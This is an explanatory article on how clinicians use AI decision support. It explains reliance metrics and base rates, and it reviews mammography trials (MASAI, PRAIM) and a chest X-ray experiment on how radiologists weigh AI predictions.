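# AI decision support in health and social care: how clinicians and caseworkers use its recommendations

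## What decision support is and how reliance on it is measured

AI decision support in health and social care is software that gives a practitioner a prediction, recommendation, alert or draft and leaves the decision to a person. Radiologists use it when reading mammograms, hospital nurses when watching for patients who are getting worse, and child-protection workers when judging which reports of maltreatment need an investigation. Most of these systems base their predictions on past records or images. More recently, practitioners have also started using large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose.

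Decision support assumes that practitioners can recognise the software's mistakes, in which case they should do better with it than without it. Practitioners who accept every recommendation add nothing to the software's output, and they get no benefit from it if they ignore it. Some common measures of practitioners' behaviour do not show which of these is happening.

### The forms advice takes

Advice here means anything the system shows the practitioner. A risk score estimates how likely an event is, such as a patient's death in hospital or a child's removal from home. It usually comes early, when the practitioner is still deciding whether a case deserves more attention. An image label appears while the clinician is reading a scan or performing a procedure. For example, the software draws a box round a suspicious patch of a mammogram, or names a disease on a chest X-ray, and the clinician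 looks again.

Alerts are usually based on a score. When a patient's score passes a threshold set by the hospital or the vendor, a message interrupts whoever is looking after that patient. These staff did not ask for the alert and are often busy with something else. Staff who have seen many alerts that needed no action respond to fewer of them, which is known as alert fatigue.

Clinicians usually have to ask an LLM for advice, for example by typing in a patient's symptoms to get a list of possible diagnoses, though some systems run in the background and comment on the notes as the clinician writes. Software that drafts text does more of the practitioner's work. It writes the visit note or the social-care assessment, and the practitioner edits and signs it. A draft often has no single recommendation to accept or reject. A caseworker may rewrite nine sentences out of ten but keep the one that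 determines how much care a person gets. The measures described below suit advice that has one right answer and fit drafts rather badly.

### How many practitioners use it

The most recent US figures come from the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, which surveyed 1,007 clinicians (margin of error 3.3 percentage points). HealthDay (2026) reported in November that 89% of them had used AI for work in the past year, while only 20% had any formal training in it. Primary care doctors mostly used it to look up information, 78% about medications and 76% about symptoms or conditions. Some 53% had used AI to review test results or imaging, and 50% to write clinical notes.

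The 89% would therefore include doctors who used AI only to transcribe appointments, as well as clinicians who took its advice on diagnosis or treatment. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed in January and February used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Most of that use was for documentation and summaries. But nearly 40% of the physicians now used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024, and such summaries can easily shape treatment decisions. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) described another survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions while worrying about its accuracy.

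Estimates vary a good deal depending on who is surveyed. *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*, from Becker's Hospital Review, draws on Gallup's workforce research and reports much lower use across all healthcare workers, with 41% using AI at all and 13% using it daily. The polling firm Ipsos found that 48% of clinicians used generative AI every day, but it surveyed only 355 healthcare professionals, and the poll's publisher, Wolters Kluwer Health, sells software to clinicians. The poll's more useful finding may be that only 27% of clinicians said their organisation had published a policy on generative AI, as TechTarget's *Survey* reports. None of these surveys focused on caseworkers in social services, so it is much less clear how widely caseworkers use such tools.

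Patients seem willing to accept AI in their care if a doctor can overrule it. HealthDay reports that in a companion survey of 5,330 US adults, 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. This safeguard protects patients only if doctors do overrule the system when it is wrong, and opinion surveys cannot establish whether they do.

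### Trust and reliance

Trust is a practitioner's attitude towards a system, meaning their stated or felt willingness to depend on it. Reliance describes their behaviour, specifically how far their decision follows the system's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to look at decisions to measure reliance.

How much people trust a system may not match how much they rely on it. A nurse who distrusts a risk score may follow it anyway because the hospital's protocol requires it. A doctor may rate a system highly because it nearly always agrees with her, even though it has never changed one of her diagnoses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they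 should.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. A good overall record doesn't show appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts every suggestion from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without ever telling good advice from bad.

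Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. It can lead a practitioner to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. The misses are harder to study because the record contains no advice to compare with the decision. Researchers can count instances of over-reliance, but automation bias is only one possible explanation for them. A practitioner who cannot check a usually accurate system may reasonably defer to it, and will still follow some wrong recommendations.

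### Deciding twice

To measure how advice affected a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Researchers usually have the participant study a case and give an answer, then see the advice and either keep or change that answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure, or a longer version of it, in 20 of the 22 studies they examined.

Suppose each case has one right answer. The informative cases are those in which the person's first answer conflicts with the advice and one of the two is right. Such a case can end in four ways, which Schemmer and colleagues set out in 2023. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used these four outcomes in an experiment in which 46 lay people tried to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. The last column of the table gives counts for an invented doctor.

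| First answer | Advice | What the person then does | Outcome | Invented doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance | 42 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance | 12 |

The table leaves out cases in which the first answer already matches the advice, because the final answer in those cases gives no information about reliance. A radiologist who has spotted a tumour, and then learns that the software marked it too, will answer "tumour" whether she gives the software great weight or ignores it. The same is true when she and the software have made the same mistake.

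Two ratios condense the table:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. The doctor in the invented example was wrong and the advice right in 60 cases. She switched to the advice in 42 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. In another 40 cases, she was right and the advice wrong. She kept her answer in 28 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70.

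The two scores need to be read together. A person who always accepts the AI's advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a person who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who switched in 70% of all disagreements, regardless of merit, would match the doctor's 0.70 on AI reliance but score only 0.30 on self-reliance. The two scores of anyone who switches indiscriminately add up to about 1, however often they switch. The doctor's add up to 1.40, a sign that she can to some extent tell good advice from bad.

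### What an agreement rate hides

Two people can agree with a system equally often but differ in how well they use its advice, so the simpler and common measure, how often the final decision matches the advice, can mislead. In the same 100 disagreements, the doctor ends up agreeing with the system 54 times, 42 times rightly and 12 times wrongly. A hypothetical colleague with the same cases and first answers switches to the system's advice in only 24 of the 60 cases where it is right, and in 30 of the 40 where it is wrong. He also agrees with the system 54 times, but his relative AI reliance is 0.40 and his relative self-reliance is 0.25. He finishes with 34 right answers, compared with her 70.

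The difference is even harder to see in real caseloads. If we add 300 cases in which both doctors' first answers matched the advice and didn't change, each doctor agrees with the system in 354 of 400 cases, or 88.5%. A hospital that tracked only acceptance of the advice would conclude that the software helped both doctors equally.

Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported agreement rates of this kind, and eight reported how often people switched, a figure with the same defect. Published over-reliance rates also need care, because ten of the 22 studies followed an older convention that counts any final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Those rates can therefore include errors that people would have made without the software. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where a person abandons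 a right answer.

The invented doctors also illustrate complementarity, which means that the person with the system performs better than either alone. In the 100 disagreements the first doctor alone was right 40 times and the system 60 times, and together they were right 70 times. Her colleague with the system managed 34, fewer than he or the system would have managed alone. (The 300 agreed cases add the same number of right answers to every total, so they do not change the ranking.)

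Complementarity depends on the quality of the system as well as the skill of the person, so the same ability to judge advice can improve on the results of a mediocre system but worsen those of a very good one. If the advice had been right in 90 of the 100 disagreements and the first doctor had still scored 0.70 on both measures, she would have finished with 63 + 7 = 70 right answers, against 90 for the system alone.

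Asking people to decide both before and after seeing the advice has drawbacks. In ordinary work the software's label is often on the image from the start, and having to commit to an answer first may change how a person treats the advice. Von Felten and colleagues also noticed that repeated exposure to the advice could alter participants' initial answers in later cases. And an expert and an accurate system seldom disagree, so both ratios may be based on only a few cases.

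### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

How much a practitioner should rely on a system depends on how often it is right, which can be measured in several ways for systems that flag cases. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a practitioner needs to know when the system flags someone.

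Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people tested. Von Felten and colleagues give the textbook example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Among 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and the test flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 women without cancer, or 990. The positive predictive value is therefore 80 out of 1,070, or about 7%. If 10% of the women had cancer, it would be about 47%. Earlier research that von Felten and colleagues cite found that some physicians gave the sensitivity, here 80%, as the chance that a flagged woman has cancer.

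A high rate of overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the advice, is not in itself evidence of under-reliance. With a positive predictive value of 7%, a clinician who dismisses a flag will be right about 93 times in 100. But dismissing every flag would miss all 80 of the cancers that the test caught, so the clinician needs to be able to tell those 80 from the 990 false alarms. Lowering the threshold does not solve this problem, because it flags more healthy people as well as more sick ones.

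### What different studies can establish

A vignette experiment uses a written or recorded case in place of a real patient or family. The researchers normally know the right answer and can decide which cases come with wrong advice, so they can calculate both reliance measures most cleanly in this setting. It is less realistic than practice, because a careless participant harms nobody and wrong advice may appear far more often than it would on a ward.

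Studies also often test the wrong people. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI instead of a working system. The review also notes that people without expertise tend to rely more on advice, especially as tasks become more complex. The rate of over-reliance among crowd workers is therefore a poor guide to the rate among radiologists, who may well over-rely less. Experiments with practising clinicians deserve more weight, even when they are smaller.

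In a randomised field trial, researchers randomly assign patients, practitioners or whole sites to work with or without the system, then compare outcomes such as cancers found, deaths and injuries to children. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough trial can show how introducing the system affects people. Trials are less good at explaining why, because they rarely record what practitioners would have decided before seeing the advice, and researchers cannot ethically plant wrong advice in the care of real patients. If a trial finds no benefit, the advice may have been poor, staff may have ignored good advice, or they may have followed it but the treatment did not help.

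Observational studies use records of ordinary work, such as logs of accepted and overridden alerts, or outcomes before and after a system was introduced. They show what practitioners do under time pressure when their decisions have real consequences, often over many thousands of cases. But practitioners do not override at random. A doctor may reject a score because she knows something about the patient that is missing from the software's data, so the overridden cases already differ from the accepted ones. Before-and-after comparisons have a similar weakness, since staffing and guidelines may have changed at the same time.

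Scoring advice as right or wrong also requires finding out what was true, which is hardest in social care. A biopsy can often settle whether a mark on a mammogram was cancer, but an agency that decides not to investigate a family may never learn what happened in the home. If it does investigate, the investigation may itself change what happens to the child.

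## Mammography: wrong advice in an experiment and AI-supported screening in practice

A screening mammogram is an X-ray examination of a woman with no symptoms, normally with two images of each breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination, although *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain this. In Germany the two radiologists work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests such as an ultrasound. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the screening of 461,818 German women. Of every 1,000 women,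 about 118 had their case discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer.

Many radiologists record their judgement on a standard scale called BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 4 and 5 suggest cancer, and 3 falls between them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) used this grouping to score trainees' answers. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it is not a diagnosis.

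Screening programmes can use AI at several points in this process. In triage, a risk score determines whether one or two radiologists read an examination. The software can also replace the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated this using mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. Other systems mark suspicious areas on the image for the radiologist to check. A safety-net prompt to look again appears only after a reader has called an examination normal, if the software rates it as highly suspicious.

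### An experiment with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system. The system suggested the right category for the first 10 mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Readers | Number | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
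|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the experiment. They did hardly better than the others when the advice was right, so they outperformed them mainly when the advice was wrong. At these rates, an inexperienced reader would get about 62% of the 40 test mammograms right and a very experienced one about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would get 70%.

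The radiologists never rated the same mammograms without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, so they may have made some of their mistakes even without the advice. But this can't fully explain a gap of 60 percentage points unless the 12 mammograms were much harder than the rest.

The experiment's design probably exaggerates how often wrong advice misleads radiologists at work. The readers first saw ten correct suggestions, which taught them to trust the system, and then had only 40 cases in which to notice that 30 per cent of its suggestions were now wrong. In routine work, radiologists can learn from months of biopsy results how far to trust the software, though a long run of good advice may also make them less careful.

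No woman's care depended on the answers, and no colleague checked them. The scoring was also strict, because a reader who chose category 4 when the right answer was 5 made an error, although in practice both categories normally lead to a biopsy. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists, but its percentages are a poor guide to error rates in a screening programme.

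### What experience protects against

Experience seems to help most when the software flags something harmless. In Dratsch's experiment, the inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that wrongly raised the BI-RADS category. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans, who read each scan both with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

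Experienced readers look more vulnerable when the software fails to flag a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Because the study compared the same readers with and without AI, it is stronger evidence of over-reliance than Dratsch's result.

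With AI, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI, but only two did so with it, even though the tool had placed three marks on the images. None of these marks scored above 35 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

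Eye-tracking showed that readers searched slightly less when the tool had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 unaided. This difference is too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity by itself. Taib's test was also even less like ordinary screening than Dratsch's in one respect, because the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience of using AI. They might have learned to search more carefully if they had used it for longer.

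Less specialised readers may also have more to gain from good advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) describes a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. A programme that withheld AI from its least experienced readers could therefore avoid the risk but also lose some of the benefit.

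### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence from actual screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in south-west Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women, about half of whom had AI-supported screening and half standard double reading.

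The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scoring below 10, and two read each one scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Readers could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more, but hid the marks until the reader turned them on, which readers were instructed to do at the end of the reading. The researchers hoped that the scores would make readers less likely to recall healthy women with low scores or miss cancers in women with high scores, and called this a "beneficial bias".

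Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a 29% higher detection rate. They recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without, but almost all the additional women recalled had cancer, and false positives rose only from 765 to 772. Readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, mainly because most examinations no longer had a second reader.

The software labelled about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues say this willingness to dismiss flags kept false positives low.

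Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's test of non-inferiority, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

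These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The next screening may have been going to find many of the other extra cancers, in which case women could benefit from earlier treatment. Some may be overdiagnosis, although the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. MASAI tested only one AI system in one country, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) identifies no other randomised trial that has shown higher cancer detection.

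### The German safety net

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger than MASAI but not randomised. At 12 sites, 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader had used that viewer. The software tagged examinations as "normal" before anyone read them if it rated them clearly unsuspicious, and its safety net alerted readers who had not flagged an examination that it rated highly suspicious.

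| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without AI | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

PRAIM's detection and recall rates in the table are statistical estimates, because the radiologists' choices had made the groups unequal. Some preferred to read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switch to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group. The correction matters a good deal for recall, because without it the AI group had the higher rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with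 38.4. Several checks supported the corrected results, but they deserve less confidence than MASAI's. Vara, the company that makes the software, was one of the institutions behind the study.

PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, since two radiologists still read every examination. Readers using AI spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time the readers who worked without AI. They calculated that leaving the examinations tagged normal unread would have cut readings by 56.7% and kept nearly all of the increase in detection.

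The safety-net records are more useful for studying reliance. The software rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, and readers received a prompt for the 2,233 they had called normal. They accepted 1,077 prompts, or 48%, and dismissed the other 1,156. The accepted prompts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, but that may be too strong, because the other reader could have spotted some of them independently.

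Radiologists could also override the software by treating an examination it had tagged normal as suspicious. They sent 8,032 such examinations to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women. Of these women, 20 had cancer that the software had missed, so the overrides led to the recall of more than 90 women without cancer for every one who had it.

### How wrong advice can mislead readers while screening improves

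The first difference between the experiments and the screening studies is how often readers encounter the most dangerous kind of error, a cancer that the AI has missed. Such cancers made up almost a quarter of Taib's cases. In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in only 20 of them, though both may have missed others. Most reassuring advice in screening is correct because so few women have cancer, so a reader can trust it too much and still miss few cancers as a result.

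A rough calculation shows how such a loss could remain hidden. Standard reading in MASAI found about 500 cancers per 100,000 women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening, which would leave about 65 of those 500 with a lower score. If readers' detection of these 65 fell by the same proportion as it did among Taib's readers, they would miss about 29. This estimate is probably too high, since some lower-scoring examinations still carry marks. But AI-supported screening in MASAI found about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women overall, so advice could have misled readers in some cases while helping them in many more.

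The timing of the advice matters too. Dratsch's readers had a suggested category in view while choosing their own, whereas a PRAIM reader had to call an examination normal before the safety net could show a prompt. The prompt therefore can't lead a reader to dismiss a cancer she has already noticed. If it is wrong, the likely result is an unnecessary discussion or recall. PRAIM's "normal" tag and MASAI's risk score carry more risk of the kind Taib found, because readers see them before or during the reading and may search less carefully.

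A second reader can catch some of these mistakes. For 152,970 women in PRAIM's AI group, one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer and the other did not see its results. Consensus conferences also filtered out false alarms, and only about half of the accepted safety-net prompts led to a recall. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined AI as the first reader and a person as the second. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong first reading by AI as after one by a person. But second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%).

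MASAI offered less of this protection because more than nine in ten examinations in its AI group had only one reader. If a cancer received a low score, no second radiologist could notice it. The interval-cancer result is reassuring, because the rate should have risen if many cancers had been missed this way.

### What the trials leave unmeasured

MASAI tested the risk scores, image marks and reduced double reading together, so its published results do not show how much of the gain came from readers changing their minds. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the software more as they saw the results of their recalls, but the trial did not measure their trust, and the difference could be due to chance.

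PRAIM comes closer, because the safety net recorded readers' decisions before and after the advice. If none of the 1,156 dismissed prompts pointed to a cancer, readers accepted every correct prompt and their relative AI reliance was 1. If 51 did, it was 204 ÷ 255 = 0.80. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for any cancers among the dismissed prompts in two to three years of follow-up.

Readers also accepted 873 prompts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Accepting a prompt was often a sensible precaution, because it only meant that colleagues would take another look, and about one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Under a strict count, though, most of these 873 acceptances would be over-reliance.

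The 48% acceptance rate is an overall figure, so individual radiologists could also have differed widely, with some accepting nearly every prompt and others almost none. MASAI is a weak test of how inexperienced readers respond to AI, because 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms.

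## Chest X-rays: how clinicians weigh a prediction and whether explanations help

The mammography trials recorded the results of whole screening programmes but very little about how much weight each radiologist gave the software. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this directly for chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that a patient had a particular condition, sometimes with an AI prediction and sometimes without. The experiment is several years old, since the paper first appeared in July 2023, but they revised the analysis as recently as August 2026.

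### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. A radiologist saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI prediction, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung is probably pus from an infection if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there has been no cough.

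The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each condition. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and studied 50 example X-rays with its predictions. In a survey at the end, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate, so general distrust probably doesn't explain how they used it.

The main analysis covers two broad findings: a cloudy area in the lungs (airspace opacity) and an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest. For each, the radiologist used a slider to report its probability and then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The slider recorded partial changes of mind, such as a move from 30% to 45%, which researchers miss if they count only switched answers.

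Most of the radiologists (159) assessed each patient once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the prediction and then again with it. The answers from the last two groups show how the prediction changed a radiologist's view of the same patient.

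Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient. They counted a condition as present if the average probability the radiologists gave was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. But the results were similar when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways, including when they kept only the clear-cut cases.

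### An accurate system that did not help on average

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader gets 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate scored 0.88, higher than the AI alone, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI's prediction did not include.

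When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they were clearly paying attention to it. But on average their estimates came no closer to the panel's verdict, whereas access to the clinical history reduced their average distance from it by 4%. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the prediction when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. The prediction also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made estimates less accurate among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Offering randomly chosen participants payments for accuracy made no significant difference.

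### The Bayesian benchmark

More information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average. Such a reasoner would start from how common the condition is and then adjust for each piece of evidence using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among patients with the condition than among those without it. The benchmark is then:

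Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the AI signal × likelihood ratio of one's own reading given the AI signal

The phrase "given the AI signal" is needed because the radiologist and the AI examine the same image, and the same shadow may have influenced both. A radiologist who notices a shadow adds less information if the AI's score already reflects it.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist sees an AI score with a likelihood ratio of 6. Her own reading alone has a ratio of 4. If the two were independent evidence, the odds of pneumonia would be 1/9 × 6 × 4 = 24/9, a probability of 73%. But if her reading adds a ratio of only 2 once she knows the AI's score, the odds are 1/9 × 6 × 2 = 12/9, or 57%. She would overstate the probability by 16 percentage points if she counted the shared evidence twice.

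The order of the steps doesn't change the result. Agarwal and colleagues start from the radiologist's own estimate, which in this example would be odds of 4/9, or a probability of 31%. The AI's score then multiplies those odds by 3 instead of the original 6, because some of the information in the score overlaps with what she has already seen. This again gives 57%.

### Two departures from the benchmark

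Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists actually revised their estimates:

Reported odds = (odds from own reading)<sup>d</sup> × (likelihood ratio of the AI signal)<sup>b</sup>

An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would adjust the AI's likelihood ratio for any overlap with her own reading. In the best-fitting version, d was 0.88, b was only 0.26, and the AI's ratio was not adjusted for overlap. The radiologists mostly kept to their own view, gave the prediction far too little weight, and treated it as independent evidence. Agarwal and colleagues call the underweighting "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias, and the assumption of independence "signal dependence neglect".

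In the invented example, these weights would move the radiologist from 31% to about 44%. The right answer is 57%, so she ends up closer to it than she was without the AI, but she makes only about half the adjustment she should.

Ignoring the overlap can make her decisions worse. Underweighting the AI can't do so by itself, because she still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Suppose she has noticed a shadow on another patient's X-ray, recognised it as harmless, and put the probability of pneumonia at 5%. The AI gives 40%, which looks like evidence of disease because it is well above the 10% base rate (the likelihood ratio is again 6). If the score only reflects the shadow she has already explained, it should hardly change her estimate. It might even count slightly against pneumonia, because the software would normally give a higher score if such a shadow were a real infection.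 The fitted weights would instead raise her estimate from 5% to about 11%, mostly because of the AI.

The experiment's results fit this account. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by comparing the ideal response to each prediction with the response of someone who ignored overlap. The last column of the table shows how the AI changed the assessments' distance from the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

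| Ideal response compared with ignoring overlap | Share of assessments | Change in distance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25.1% | −0.095 (better) |
| Same direction, smaller | 52.4% | +0.032 (worse) |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 (worse) |

These three effects, weighted by their shares of the assessments, add up to almost exactly zero because a large benefit in a quarter of the assessments offset smaller losses in the rest.

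The explanation is less certain than the results. Random assignment established that the AI gave no average benefit and that uncertain predictions did harm. The researchers inferred the two mistakes from a model they had not registered in advance, and another model might fit as well. They ruled out one simple alternative, that radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's for fear of missing something. That rule could never lower an estimate, yet radiologists lowered theirs when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

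The weight of 0.26 is an average, so radiologists can give the system too little weight overall and still follow it in cases where they should have stuck to their own judgement. Automation neglect is therefore compatible with the mammography experiments, in which wrong suggestions swayed even experienced readers. The form of the advice may also matter, since Dratsch's readers saw a definite category and the chest X-ray radiologists saw a probability.

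Results also varied between radiologists, and 48% of them improved with AI. Earlier work cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that a better predictor was how well radiologists judged their own accuracy. This makes sense under the benchmark, because a radiologist has to know how much to trust her own reading to give the AI the right weight.

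### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital might do better to keep the two apart. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's score for each case to calculate whether the X-ray should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who can see the prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, seeing the prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did better without seeing its prediction.

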